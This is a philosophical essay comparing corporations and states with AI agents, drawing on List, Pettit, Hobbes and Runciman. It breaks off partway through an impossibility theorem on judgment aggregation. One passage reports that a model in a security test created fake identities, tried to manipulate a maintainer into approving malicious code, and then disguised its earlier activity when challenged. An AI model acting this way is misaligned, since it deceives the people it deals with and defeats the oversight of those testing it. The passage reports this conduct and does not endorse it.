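# Corporations and States as Artificial Agents, and Whether AI Agents Are a Further Case

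## Why corporations and states are called artificial agents

An artificial agent is something that people have made and that can pursue goals and act in the world. Philosophers and political theorists use the term for corporations and states as well as for robots and software. People establish corporations and states, write their rules and fill their offices, and these bodies then own land, borrow money, sign treaties and fight wars in their own name. Many are also power holders, meaning that their decisions can change what other people can do or what happens to them. For example, a central bank affects borrowers across a whole country when it raises interest rates.

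More recently, people have built AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by choosing and taking actions themselves. AI systems already make or help make decisions about driving, medical diagnosis, investment and military targets. AI agents might therefore be a further case of the powerful nonhuman agents that people already live under. This idea has older roots. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial person in the seventeenth century, and the political theorist David Runciman argues that people handed power to artificial agents when they built modern states and corporations. The closest philosophical comparison comes from Christian List, who had earlier developed a theory of group agency with Philip Pettit. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argued that firms, states and AI systems can all be agents in the same sense, though he conceded in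 a footnote a difference between them that matters greatly to whether AI agents are a further case.

### What it takes to be an agent

List calls something an intentional agent if it has representational states, has motivational states, and can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. Representational states encode how things are (the agent's "beliefs"), and motivational states encode how the agent would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals"). His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen.

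In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) deliberately sets a low standard for agency. An agent must be flexible, able to pursue a goal across circumstances that differ in ways that matter. A small robot whose only goal is to stand bottles and glasses upright on a table counts as an agent, because it scans the table, finds a bottle on its side, and adjusts its grip and approach to the bottle's size and position. Pettit does not count a sunflower that turns with the sun, because it copes with only one narrow kind of change.

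A supermarket chain easily counts as an agent. Its beliefs are in the sales forecasts and accounts its board has approved, its goals are in the targets the board has adopted, and it acts on both when it closes one shop and opens another. It will close the shop even if a regional manager privately thinks the forecast is wrong.

One example of an AI agent comes from a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, a model that the company Anthropic had not yet released. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported on the test in August 2026. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier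 activity to look harmless. It is hard to describe this behaviour without mentioning what the model took to be true, what it was trying to achieve, and how it changed its methods when the situation changed.

Some philosophers and AI researchers still doubt that such a system has beliefs. A language model may answer the same question differently when users word it differently, and critics have called these models "stochastic parrots", whose outputs merely fit the statistics of their training text. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a system trained only to predict text may still acquire internal states that function as beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. As evidence, he cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found single units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when things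 happened. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly concludes that agents built on language models can have both beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts of what these are. The exceptions include accounts that require an internal structure like a human's.

The parrot objection looks weaker for a system that pursues a plan over many steps than for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Barandiaran and Almendros, whose work Fourie reports, raise an objection that does not depend on performance. They hold that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, have standards that come from its own conditions of survival, and actively regulate its interactions with its environment. They conclude that current language models are not agents. It is not obvious that a corporation would pass their test either, although the possibility of bankruptcy gives it something like conditions of survival.

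### Whether groups are really agents or only spoken of that way

A group agent is an organised body of members that is an intentional agent in its own right. Most collections of people are not group agents. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not form one, and List thinks that workers on strike do not either, even though they act together. Pettit gives the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and carry out a plan, but nothing about how the group is organised determines what it would have done if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff instead. The organisation of a company or a church usually does determine what it would do in a different situation, because it includes procedures for deciding what to do next, and those procedures survive changes of staff.

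Still, one might say that "Microsoft intends to raise profits" is shorthand for the intentions of some managers and shareholders. List's reply is an argument with two premises:

1. Nobody can make sense of how certain organised groups behave without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If a property is indispensable for explaining how a thing behaves, that gives provisional grounds for believing that the thing really has the property.

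List argues that we have provisional grounds for believing that corporations and states really are agents. His first premise is that the social sciences explain their behaviour by treating them as agents. Economists model the firm as a rational actor, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm fits that model better than any human does. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. His second premise is that we have grounds to believe in whatever our best explanations need. Physicists accept gravity and electromagnetic fields for this reason, and List asks for the same treatment for firms. The grounds are provisional in both cases, since a better theory might not need these entities.

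The obvious objection is that it can be useful to speak of a group as an agent even if it isn't one. Commentators say that the bond market is nervous about a budget, but nobody thinks it has a mind, and Pettit himself accepts that this is a metaphor. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, says the same of much of List's evidence, since theorists who model states as players usually do so for convenience and do not believe that a state is an agent. In an older version of the objection, summarised by Fourie, the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argues that persons literally have intentions because each has a conscious mind, while groups have them only in an "as if" sense.

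List can answer that he argued from indispensability, not usefulness. The bond market fails that test because traders' individual choices explain its movements. The dispute therefore comes down to the first premise, and Moen's more specific complaint against it concerns members' strategic voting. He starts from a principle of parsimony that List and Pettit also accept, namely that one should ascribe no more mentality to a system than its behaviour requires. Suppose a board of three votes on the reasons for a step and binds itself to whatever conclusion the accepted reasons support. All three members believe that the first reason is true, but two of them vote against it because they dislike the conclusion. The board now officially holds a belief that every member thinks is false. Someone who treats the board as a single mind will find this error baffling, since the evidence was plain to everybody,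 but the members' motives readily explain it. Moen had already argued in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021) that believers in group agents overlook this sort of behaviour.

The example shows that an observer who attends only to the group will miss things, but it seems less successful as a proof that the group is not an agent. Once the board has recorded its false belief, the company will order supplies and sign contracts based on it, so a supplier who wants to predict the company should read the minutes and ignore what the directors think in private. Other critics attack the logic of List and Pettit's core inference. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that even if a group must often believe what few of its members believe, it does not follow that facts about the group are hard to reduce to facts about individuals. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026)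 still asks whether groups really exist, and compares List and Pettit's theory with experimental research on how humans came to coordinate their intentions.

Some also suspect that talk of AI agents' goals is just a useful fiction about a machine. List answers that one thing can have several correct descriptions. A human being is also a biophysical system, but nobody explains an election by describing neurons firing. A computer is electricity running through chips, but no software engineer could work at that level alone. So a low-level description of an AI system does not show that a description in terms of goals is wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further than List, holding that anything people can usefully predict by treating it as an agent is by definition an agent. List counts such success only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

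Moen's objection depends on the parts of a group being agents with plans of their own. He grants that neurons are not such agents, and the units of a neural network are not either. If he is right, an AI agent might have a better claim than a corporation to be a real agent.

### Legal persons

Lawyers usually call a corporation a legal person, which is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. *Legal Personhood*, a short academic survey, gives the more abstract definition that most lawyers use: a being that holds rights or duties under some legal system, or at least can hold rights. Companies have this status because they could hardly function without it. A bank, for example, needs to own money and take defaulting borrowers to court.

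Something can be a legal person without being an agent. In section 14 of the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, New Zealand's Parliament declared Te Awa Tupua, the Whanganui River, to be a legal person. The law came out of a settlement with the Māori of the river and partly aimed to protect the river in the long term. Three years earlier, New Zealand had given the same kind of status to Te Urewera, a mountainous region in the North Island. Community Law's guide *Legal personality for maunga awa and other natural features of the land* compares this status to that of a registered company, which has a legal identity separate from its shareholders. The comparison is legally sound, but the river has no picture of its surroundings and no goals, and people have to speak for it.

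Agency without legal personhood is just as common. On List's definition, a wolf and a well-run smuggling ring are both intentional agents, though neither is a legal person. Fourie also draws a legal distinction between being a legal person and being able to create rights and duties through one's own acts. A newborn, for example, is a legal person but cannot sign a contract.

Whether AI agents should become legal persons is a separate question from whether they are agents. *Hybrid theory of corporate legal personhood and its application to artificial intelligence* starts from the position that anything can be a legal person, though there may be strong practical reasons to refuse some things that status. On that view, a legislature could grant legal personhood to a simple chatbot or withhold it from a far more capable system, and neither decision would change what either system can do.

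### Three kinds of hardware

Philosophers of mind have long argued that whether something is an agent depends on how its internal states work together, not on what it is made of. List applies this to groups. He says agency can run on at least three kinds of "hardware": biological in humans and other animals, electronic in robots and AI systems, and social in group agents. In a group agent, people following rules play the role that circuits play in a computer. He borrows the phrase "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems, institutions and other social procedures that can be studied as computations. Group agents and AI systems both combine information from many sources, revise their beliefs as new information arrives, and have to keep those beliefs reasonably consistent to function.

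List concludes from this that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social rather than electronic hardware. If so, AI in the wide sense is centuries old, and people have had a lot of practice living with it. Laukyte (2017) had already used the parallel in *Artificial agents among us* to argue about rights. She reasoned that the law gives corporations rights even though they, like software, are not human, so it would be inconsistent to refuse similar rights to software that met the same conditions.

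How much the claim establishes depends on how one defines AI. List prefers to define it by what a system can do, regardless of the technology, so a competent ministry counts as AI almost automatically. That definition is reasonable for deciding whether two things are both agents, but the technology may be the first thing to ask about for working out how each can go wrong or who can stop it.

### Made up of people, or only made by them

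Prompted by two referees, List concedes that people relate differently to group agents and AI systems. He writes that group agents "coalesce out of human agents", whereas AI agents do not. A group agent consists of people, and its acts are made up of what its members do. People design an AI system and set it going, but they are not parts of it.

Philosophers call the first relation supervenience. A group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes if the group's could not differ unless the members' did. Suppose a rowing club's committee of three decides by majority, and two members want to buy a new boat while the third does not. The club then wants the boat, and as long as the rules stay the same, it cannot stop wanting it unless at least one member changes their mind. The reverse does not hold, because the third member could decide in favour of the boat without changing the club's view.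 Real groups are often more complicated. List and Pettit show in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) that a group's view on one question may depend on what its members think about several others, but the group's attitudes still depend on those of its members as a whole.

Now suppose that the club has an AI agent look for a second-hand boat. On Monday the agent decides to bid for one, but it would have held back if a better boat had come up that morning. The people involved, including the engineers who trained the model and the committee, could have the same attitudes in both cases, so the agent's attitudes do not supervene on theirs. The engineers' work is part of the history that produced the agent. List compares them to parents, who do much to shape a person but do not thereby make her decisions.

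List thinks that this helps his case, because AI doesn't raise the worry that supervenience will let a critic reduce a group to its members, which he and Pettit needed formal results to answer. He also observes that AI systems may become more autonomous than any group agent, since they can run with little or no human input once in operation. Someone interested in power rather than metaphysics will find this second point uncomfortable, because every decision of a corporation or a state has to pass through people. Pettit notes that ants keep a colony going by more or less mechanical responses, whereas the members of a human group have to go along with it intentionally, knowing at least roughly that they are playing a part. They need not do it gladly or freely. A worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation has no acceptable choice, but she still knows what she is doing when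 she turns up. An AI agent has no such members. It depends on people who build data centres and supply electricity, but they are not part of it, and none of them carries out its particular decisions.

List expects technology to blur the boundaries between the kinds of hardware he distinguishes, and a company that hands part of its work to AI agents already combines more than one kind.

### Four questions to ask of any artificial agent

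The question "is it an agent?" has the same answer for a ministry and a capable AI system, so comparing them requires questions whose answers can differ. The first is who or what makes the decision. In some groups one person does, and Pettit notes that a group under a dictator may not be a group agent, only an individual acting through many people. In other groups a procedure produces the decision, which may match no member's own opinion. In an AI agent, a trained model produces it.

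Because corporations and states are made up of people, those people can refuse to carry out a decision. A clerk can lose the file and a soldier can decline to fire, and the leaders of any organisation have to take this into account, even where refusal has severe consequences for the clerk or soldier. An AI model may also decline a task, but then the decision-maker itself is declining, since no second party stands between its decision and the act.

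A third question is whether the agent can be given reasons and made to answer for what it does. Pettit calls such an agent "conversable". He argues that group agents are well placed to make commitments, because when an authorised spokesperson states the group's intention, that settles what the intention is, and the group cannot later claim to have been mistaken about it. One of List's referees asked whether organisations are conversable only because the people in them are, which would count against AI systems being conversable. List replies that an agent is conversable if it responds to reasons as a whole, by whatever mechanism, though he does not claim that any AI system yet does so fully. The question also bears on who is to blame for a harm when the individuals involved deserve little of the blame, and on List's proposal that regulators should license powerful agents only if someone can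 answer for them.

Finally, corporations, states and AI models differ in how easily outsiders can change or end them. A legislature can rewrite company law, and a court can wind up a company against its directors' wishes. Doing the same to a state usually takes a revolution or a war. A developer can retrain an AI model or switch it off, as long as the developer knows what the model is doing and controls the machines it runs on.

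## The state as an artificial person, from Hobbes to Runciman

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, while living in exile in Paris. The English Civil War had recently ended, and the Thirty Years War had killed people across Europe on a scale that terrified him. He argued that people who would otherwise fight one another could live in peace by making an artificial agent, the state, and letting it act for all of them. *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, by the historian Quentin Skinner (1999), describes Hobbes as the first major philosopher to organise a theory of government around the person of the state. Runciman draws on *Leviathan* for his argument about AI.

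### A machine whose parts are people

Hobbes begins *Leviathan* by saying that God made nature and that people imitate God's art when they build a watch or any other automaton, an engine that moves itself by springs and wheels. He asks why such engines should not count as having an artificial life, since a heart is only a spring, nerves are strings and joints are wheels. People can go further, he says, and imitate a human being by making a commonwealth or state. This is an "artificial man" who is larger and stronger than natural ones and whose purpose is to protect them. In Hobbes's comparison, sovereignty is the state's soul, officials are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and civil war is its death.

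Hobbes adds that "man" is both the matter and the maker of this artificial man. The people who make a state are also its material, whereas a watchmaker is not part of the watch. An AI agent has no such human material, as List conceded.

Readers can easily make too much of the word "automaton", which Hobbes used only once in *Leviathan*, as Bhorat (2019) notes in *Automata in the Political Thought of Thomas Hobbes*. When Hobbes translated the Greek historian Thucydides, he rendered forms of the word as "by chance" or "of its own accord", for example for fires that start although nobody has lit them. But in a later dispute about free will with the bishop John Bramhall, he argued that the Greeks and Romans had used the word for motions whose causes they could not see, and he denied that anything really sets itself in motion. So if Hobbes was consistent, his state only appears to move itself,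 and Bhorat suggests that a political thinker, like an architect, must first set it going from outside.

### Actors, authors and a bridge

In chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes explains how a crowd of separate people can perform a single act, which the comparison with a machine does not explain. A person, in his sense, is someone whose words and actions count either as his own or as representing those of another man or thing. He traces the word to the Latin *persona*, a stage mask. He calls someone who acts in his own name a natural person and someone who acts in another's name an artificial person. Skinner shows that Hobbes later used "artificial person" for the party being represented instead, and in that sense the state is an artificial person.

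Hobbes calls the representative the "actor" and the one who owns the action the "author". Authority is the right to do an act, and the author gives that right to the actor. If a merchant commissions a broker to buy a ship, the purchase binds the merchant as if he had made it himself. If the broker then buys a second ship without permission, that purchase binds only the broker. A seller who did not check the broker's authority took that risk. Skinner traces the idea to Roman law, under which the owners of ships and shops could be liable for what their captains and managers did.

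The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that attributed actions are not really actions. If a master orders a servant to give money to a stranger, the financial result may be the same as if the master had paid, but it was the servant who acted. Skinner replies that Hobbes needs only the weaker claim that the master must take responsibility for the payment as though he had made it himself. This seems right, and it shows that Hobbes's theory explains whose an action is without explaining how anyone decided on it.

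Because one person can own an action that another performs, Hobbes can extend the theory to things that do nothing themselves. A church, a hospital or a bridge cannot authorise anyone, but a rector, master or overseer can still act for it. The overseer of a bridge might collect money for repairs, with authority from the bridge's owner. Guardians act for children and for adults who have lost the use of reason. Hobbes thought the gods of the ancient world did not exist, but they still held land and goods, because the state appointed priests to act for them. All of these arrangements require a civil government that can enforce them.

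On Skinner's reading of Hobbes, the right to appoint such a representative may belong to the owner, as with the bridge, to a governor, as with a child or a hospital, or to the state, as with the gods. It may also belong to whoever brought the represented being into existence, since Hobbes gives a mother authority over her infant where there is no government. A company that claimed the right to appoint a spokesman for an AI model could appeal to owning the model or to having made it.

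### How a crowd becomes a state

A population is not a natural person either. Hobbes insists that a multitude is many, and that it becomes one person only when it has one representative. In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, he explains why people would want this. Promises without force behind them give no security. A small group cannot defend itself, and a large one whose members all follow their own judgment falls apart once its common enemy has gone. Bees and ants manage without a government, but Hobbes thinks people compete for honour and often believe they could run things better than those in charge. They therefore need a common power, which they set up as follows:

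1. Each person agrees with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, provided that the others do the same.
2. Each person also authorises whatever that man or assembly does for the common peace and safety.
3. The multitude now has a single representative, and this makes it one person, the commonwealth or state.
4. The representative is the sovereign. The sovereign's public acts count as the state's acts, and every subject is an author of them.

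Skinner complains that even good commentators confuse the last two steps. The agreement creates the state, and the sovereign only represents it. A king holds an office that he does not own, and when he signs a law in his public role, the state has made the law. This is why a state's acts can still count as its own after the king who performed them dies.

Hobbes draws severe conclusions in chapter 18 of *Leviathan*. The subjects make their agreement with one another, so the sovereign has promised them nothing and cannot break the agreement. Someone who voted against the sovereign must accept the majority's choice. A subject who complains that the sovereign has injured him is complaining about an act of which he is himself an author, and a rebel whom the sovereign kills is the author of his own punishment. The sovereign can still act wickedly, but cannot do a subject an injustice in the strict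 sense.

Few people today would accept this, because it is hard to see why someone should answer for a war they opposed and could not have stopped. But Hobbes's subjects are not powerless. In chapter 17 he describes the sovereign as using the combined power of the people who authorized it, and it has no other strength. They supply the soldiers and the money, even though they do not make the decisions.

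Most people have also never made such an agreement. Brito Vieira, in *Making Up and Making Real*, points out that Hobbes writes "as if" every man should say the words of the covenant to every other. On her reading, he is offering people a shared way of imagining their relations, not describing an event that took place. The state becomes real because they go on acting as though they had bound themselves, and it would end if they stopped.

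### What kind of person is the state?

Hobbes says that words and actions can belong to someone either "truly" or "by fiction", but he does not clearly say which applies to the state. In 1999 Skinner argued that the state is a "purely artificial person" but not a fictitious one. A purely artificial person can act only through representatives and cannot appoint them itself. His example of a fictitious person is Agamemnon in a play. The audience treats the actor's words as Agamemnon's, but only by suspending disbelief, because there is nobody else they could properly belong to. The overseer of a bridge, by contrast, really has been authorised by its owner, so his acts truly count as the bridge's. By the same reasoning, the sovereign's acts truly count as the state's.

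Runciman disagreed in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000) and held that the state is a person by fiction. Hobbes's own wording gives this some support, because chapter 16 introduces the church, the hospital and the bridge as things that can be represented "by fiction". Skinner had to call that phrase misleading, and relied on later works in which Hobbes dropped it. Skinner also admitted that the state, like Agamemnon, is little more than a word without someone to play its part. According to Brito Vieira, who also defends Runciman's view, Skinner has since accepted it.

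Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth*, rejects the terms of the dispute. He argues against both men that Hobbes compares the commonwealth to an artificial man or an artificial god, but never calls it an artificial or fictitious person. He thinks the commonwealth also includes the multitude, the flesh-and-blood people who are disposed to behave in certain ways. The disagreement is partly about labels, since Hobbes does define the commonwealth as "one person" in chapter 17. But Simendić's argument is a useful correction to any reading that treats the state as independent of its population.

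The dispute bears on AI because it raises the question of whether an artificial person must have human authors. On either reading, Hobbes seems to think it must. Authority is a right to act, and somebody must hold that right before passing it on. A bridge's overseer gets it from the owner or a government, and a state's sovereign gets it from the subjects. Runciman's reading arguably makes the artificial person depend even more on people, because they also have to keep up the fiction.

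An AI system could become an artificial person the way a bridge does, if its owner or the state appointed a human to act for it. This would settle who could sign contracts for the system, but it would not show that the system decides anything. An AI agent that acts for someone else is harder to fit into Hobbes's scheme. It acts as Hobbes's actor does, and the person who deployed it seems to be the author of whatever it does within its commission. When a human actor goes beyond his commission, Hobbes holds only the actor responsible. An AI agent has no property and nobody can sue it, so under his rule the other party would have no remedy. Hobbes did not need to consider this case, because all his actors were people or assemblies of people.

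So his theory supports only part of the comparison between states and AI agents. It shows how something people have made can own actions, debts and laws. But on the definition of agency that List uses, a thing can be an agent without anyone having authorised it. An AI agent that acts against its instructions may be an agent of that kind.

### The argument of The Handover

Runciman compared states and corporations with thinking machines in a 2017 talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines*, at a symposium on kinds of intelligence. He developed the comparison at length in *The Handover* (2023). People now fear that they will build superhuman machines, come to rely on them and lose control of them. Runciman argues that this has happened before, since for several hundred years people have been building artificial versions of themselves, which they call states and corporations.

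Runciman thinks Hobbes's state is closer to an algorithm, a procedure for producing certain results, than to a literal robot, because nobody can see or touch it. The historian George Dyson had gone further and treated it as a diffuse artificial brain that combines the thoughts of many people. Runciman finds this idea attractive but thinks it does not fit, because Hobbes never credited the state with an intelligence of its own and thought that groups were usually stupider than their members. Hobbes preferred monarchy partly for this reason. He knew that a king might be a fool, but the machinery of the state was supposed to work whoever was in charge.

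Runciman therefore calls the state an artificial agent. It outdoes people "not in the realm of thought but in the realm of consequences". A president who decides to impose a tariff may reason no better about trade than a shopkeeper, but customs officers at every port will carry out the decision. The philosopher Luc Foisneau discusses an early draft of the argument in *An answer to David Runciman* (2021). He says Runciman wants people to stop contrasting artificial with natural intelligence and to ask about artificial agency, which makes AI a political problem as well as a technical one.

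In groups and machines, the ability to act can be separate from the ability to think. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing. The migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar supplied collective strength but had no say in the plans, while a team of architects may make every decision without doing any of the physical work. Runciman uses such cases to argue that something can be very powerful without being clever. If he is right, it would be a mistake to wait until AI systems outthink people before worrying about what they can do.

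Runciman argues that modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with ancient Rome or the medieval Church, because people can copy them. A form of government or a type of company that works in one place can be set up in another with different people. He points to Denmark and South Korea, which are both prosperous although they otherwise share little. He traces the modern state to the seventeenth century and the modern corporation to the eighteenth and nineteenth. As they spread, economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this the "First Singularity", borrowing futurists' term for a predicted moment when machines transform human life. He acknowledges that people also credit the change to science, industry, capitalism or luck, and claims only that states and corporations made it possible.

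States and corporations then produced AI by paying for the research and building the computers, and they now compete to control the results. Runciman thinks cooperation may be worse than competition. He suspects that states, corporations and AI systems have more in common with one another than with human beings, so they might come to work together in ways that leave people out.

Runciman says that states and corporations are not purely mechanical, because they have human parts, and that they have so far been unable to escape their human origins and make-up entirely. He compares Hobbes's state to Frankenstein's monster, except that its parts are still alive and join in willingly. AI matters to him partly because it might remove this limit. By his own account, then, the parallel between AI and older artificial agents is incomplete, and the most dangerous case is a state that no longer needs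 people to carry out its decisions.

In a November 2023 interview with the journalist Helen Lewis (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*), Runciman gave the example of the confrontation between China and the United States over Taiwan, which he compared to a game of chicken. Each side wants the other to believe that it will not back down, and one way to convince an opponent is to take humans out of the chain of command, since a machine will have no qualms. He also argued that if AI-controlled weapons do kill everyone, it will be because people lost control of their political and economic machines. In practice, it is hard to separate losing control of those machines from losing control of the weapons, because a government that handed a launch decision to software would have lost control of both.

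Runciman's other example in the interview supports his argument less well. OpenAI's board had just dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Runciman said this was a bit like ChatGPT firing him. He meant that a company's structure can matter more than the brilliance of anyone in it. But Altman was back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the formal power to remove him, but it had underestimated the people who made up the company.

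### Objections to the parallel

Oliver Eagleton (2023) is the book's harshest critic. In his *New Statesman* review, *David Runciman's armchair politics*, he complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses the word as though it meant "collective". This is a little unfair, because the first chapter explains that an automaton is something "made not born". But Eagleton has found a real difficulty, since people also make clubs, churches and tribes, and Runciman does not want to call ancient Rome a robot. Runciman therefore needs the claim about copying to separate modern organisations from older ones.

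Eagleton attacks that claim too. He notes that feudalism spread across large parts of the world, and that nobody can explain the present British and Bolivian states as two copies of one design without discussing colonialism and revolution. The objection seems strong against states and weaker against companies. In most countries, two people can set up a company by filing a standard form, and it will have much the same legal powers as a company anywhere else, but nobody can set up a working state by copying a constitution. AI models are far easier to copy than either, since a second copy can run on another machine without anyone having to recruit staff or win their loyalty.

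Eagleton's most serious charge concerns the word "we" in the subtitle of Runciman's book, *How We Gave Control of our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*. Indians under British rule and Native Americans whom settlers massacred did not give up control of their lives willingly, and Eagleton calls what happened to them a smash-and-grab. Hobbes argued that people who submit to a conqueror out of fear have authorised him too, but hardly anyone would now accept that. Without that argument, Runciman's story of a handover describes only some of the people whom states and corporations came to rule. The same problem arises with AI, because only a few people build and deploy AI agents, and those affected may not have agreed to any of it.

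Eagleton also denies that the state was ever as independent as Runciman suggests. He thinks it served a particular class by opening markets and securing cheap labour, and that Runciman's autonomous state is a political ideal passed off as history. The interview lends this some support, since Runciman praises the American state for being an impersonal machine that outlasts its presidents and criticises Donald Trump for making it personal. A state that serves a class can still be an agent, just as a lawyer who serves an employer can. But if powerful groups steer the state, people worried about an alliance between states and AI should look first at who controls both.

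Blake Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, a mostly favourable piece for the *Literary Review*, takes a different lesson from the book. In Smith's reading, states and corporations are the best means people have of restraining AI, but they are also using it in ways that reduce freedom, so people will have to repair these older institutions to deal with AI. Smith describes states and corporations as "artificial intelligences" and says that Hobbes thought of the state in such terms. Runciman's first chapter rejects this label for Hobbes's state, but Runciman has invited the confusion. In remarks that David Garcia (2023) quoted on a mailing list, he called corporations artificial decision-making machines and said that they are smart, though not in a human way.

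Runciman also allows that groups can think well. *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), Bryan Appleyard's review in Engelsberg Ideas, quotes a later passage on the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, who showed how a large number of voters can be right more often than any one of them. Runciman suggests there that a well-run democracy might achieve a "genuine collective artificial intelligence" that Hobbes's Leviathan never could. His contrast between thought and action is therefore best read as a claim about Hobbes's design, and it leaves open how well real institutions think.

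### Are corporations a slow form of AI?

Other writers had compared corporations with AI before Runciman's book appeared. Garcia thought the book came late to the subject and cited the 2003 documentary *The Corporation*. In a December 2017 talk, *Dude, you broke the future!*, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as very old, very slow AIs. He had in mind the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A company that pursues profit whatever the damage looks rather similar, and Stross thought the history of corporations could help people predict what AI will do.

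The writer Ted Chiang made a related argument the same month in a BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Elon Musk had imagined an AI meant to pick strawberries that ended up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that such a machine lacks insight, by which he meant the ability to step back and question one's own goal, and that corporations already lack it. He conceded that the people who run corporations are capable of insight, but thought that capitalism does not reward them for using it. The concession matters because an employee who sees that the company has taken its goal too far can object, resign or tell a newspaper, even if the company punishes her for it.

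Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the website Arbital. He accepts that a corporation can do far more than one person when it can divide a task among many workers, such as building a thousand houses at once. But he argues that when a problem needs one mind to see the answer, a corporation does about as well as the best person it can put on it. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet with advice from strong young players.

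No single engineer understands the whole of an airliner, and in that sense the company that builds it knows more than any of its employees. But some employee understands each part, and an inspector with the right training can follow the reasoning. Regulators have controlled corporations, to the extent they have, partly because the people inside them do not think much better than the people outside. Overseers of an AI system that outthought them would lack that advantage. Yudkowsky's reply therefore does little to undermine Runciman's claim that states and corporations have superhuman effects, but it does more to weaken the hope that centuries of dealing with them have prepared people for machines with superhuman minds.

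Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans also compare AI with older institutions, but reach a very different conclusion from List's. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, they argue that people should not think of large models as intelligent agents. They class them with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which allow people to use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know about a good, and a bureaucracy sorts many individual cases into categories that officials can handle. A language model does something similar with an enormous amount of text.

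This is a good description of a model that summarises a report on request. It is less convincing for an AI agent such as Mythos 5, which invented false identities and changed its tactics during a test. A social technology can also be an agent. A tax office, for example, condenses information about millions of households, but it also decides whom to investigate and sends out inspectors.

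## A court of three judges: decisions that no member holds

A group can reach a decision that every one of its members thinks is wrong, even if they all vote honestly and reason without mistakes. Such cases bear on whether groups are agents, because the simplest sceptical view is that a group's opinion is just the opinion of most of its members. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who wrote that when people say the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws, they mean that all or most industrial workers are. List allows that Quinton may be right about the working class, which is too loosely connected to be an agent, but a court's decision cannot always be read as the opinion of all or most of its judges.

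### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges hold these views:

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
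| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the court takes a majority vote on each question, it will hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because Judges A and B accept that there was a contract, Judges A and C accept that the defendant broke it, and only Judge A accepts both.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts, where lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox. The court can vote on the premises and find the defendant liable, or vote on the conclusion and find the defendant not liable, so the choice of procedure decides the case. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls it a discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that tries to reach a view on connected questions.

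With three premises the result can be more extreme. Suppose the defendant is liable only if the claimant also sued within the time limit, and each judge rejects a different premise:

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Sued in time? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

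A majority of two to one accepts each premise, so a court that votes on premises will find the defendant liable even though all three judges think this is wrong. They agree that the claim fails but disagree about why. In List and Pettit's own example, three employees who jointly own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they could bear the loss of pay, but each employee rejects one of these claims and so opposes the plan.

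The questions can come up at different meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions count in favour of doing so, whatever most members think of those cuts.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that replacing simple majority voting with any other rule from a very broad class would not avoid the problem.

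Their theorem concerns a group of *n* members, where *n* is at least two, who make judgments on a set of propositions *X*. This set includes two basic propositions, *P* and *Q*, such as "there was a valid contract" and "the defendant broke it". It also includes *P* ∧ *Q*, meaning that both are true, and ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*), meaning that they are not both true. *J*ᵢ is the set of propositions in *X* that member *i* accepts. The theorem assumes that every member's set is:

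- complete, so that for each proposition in *X* the member accepts either it or its negation;
- consistent, so that the member never accepts both;
- deductively closed, so that the member accepts every proposition in *X* that follows logically from the others they accept.

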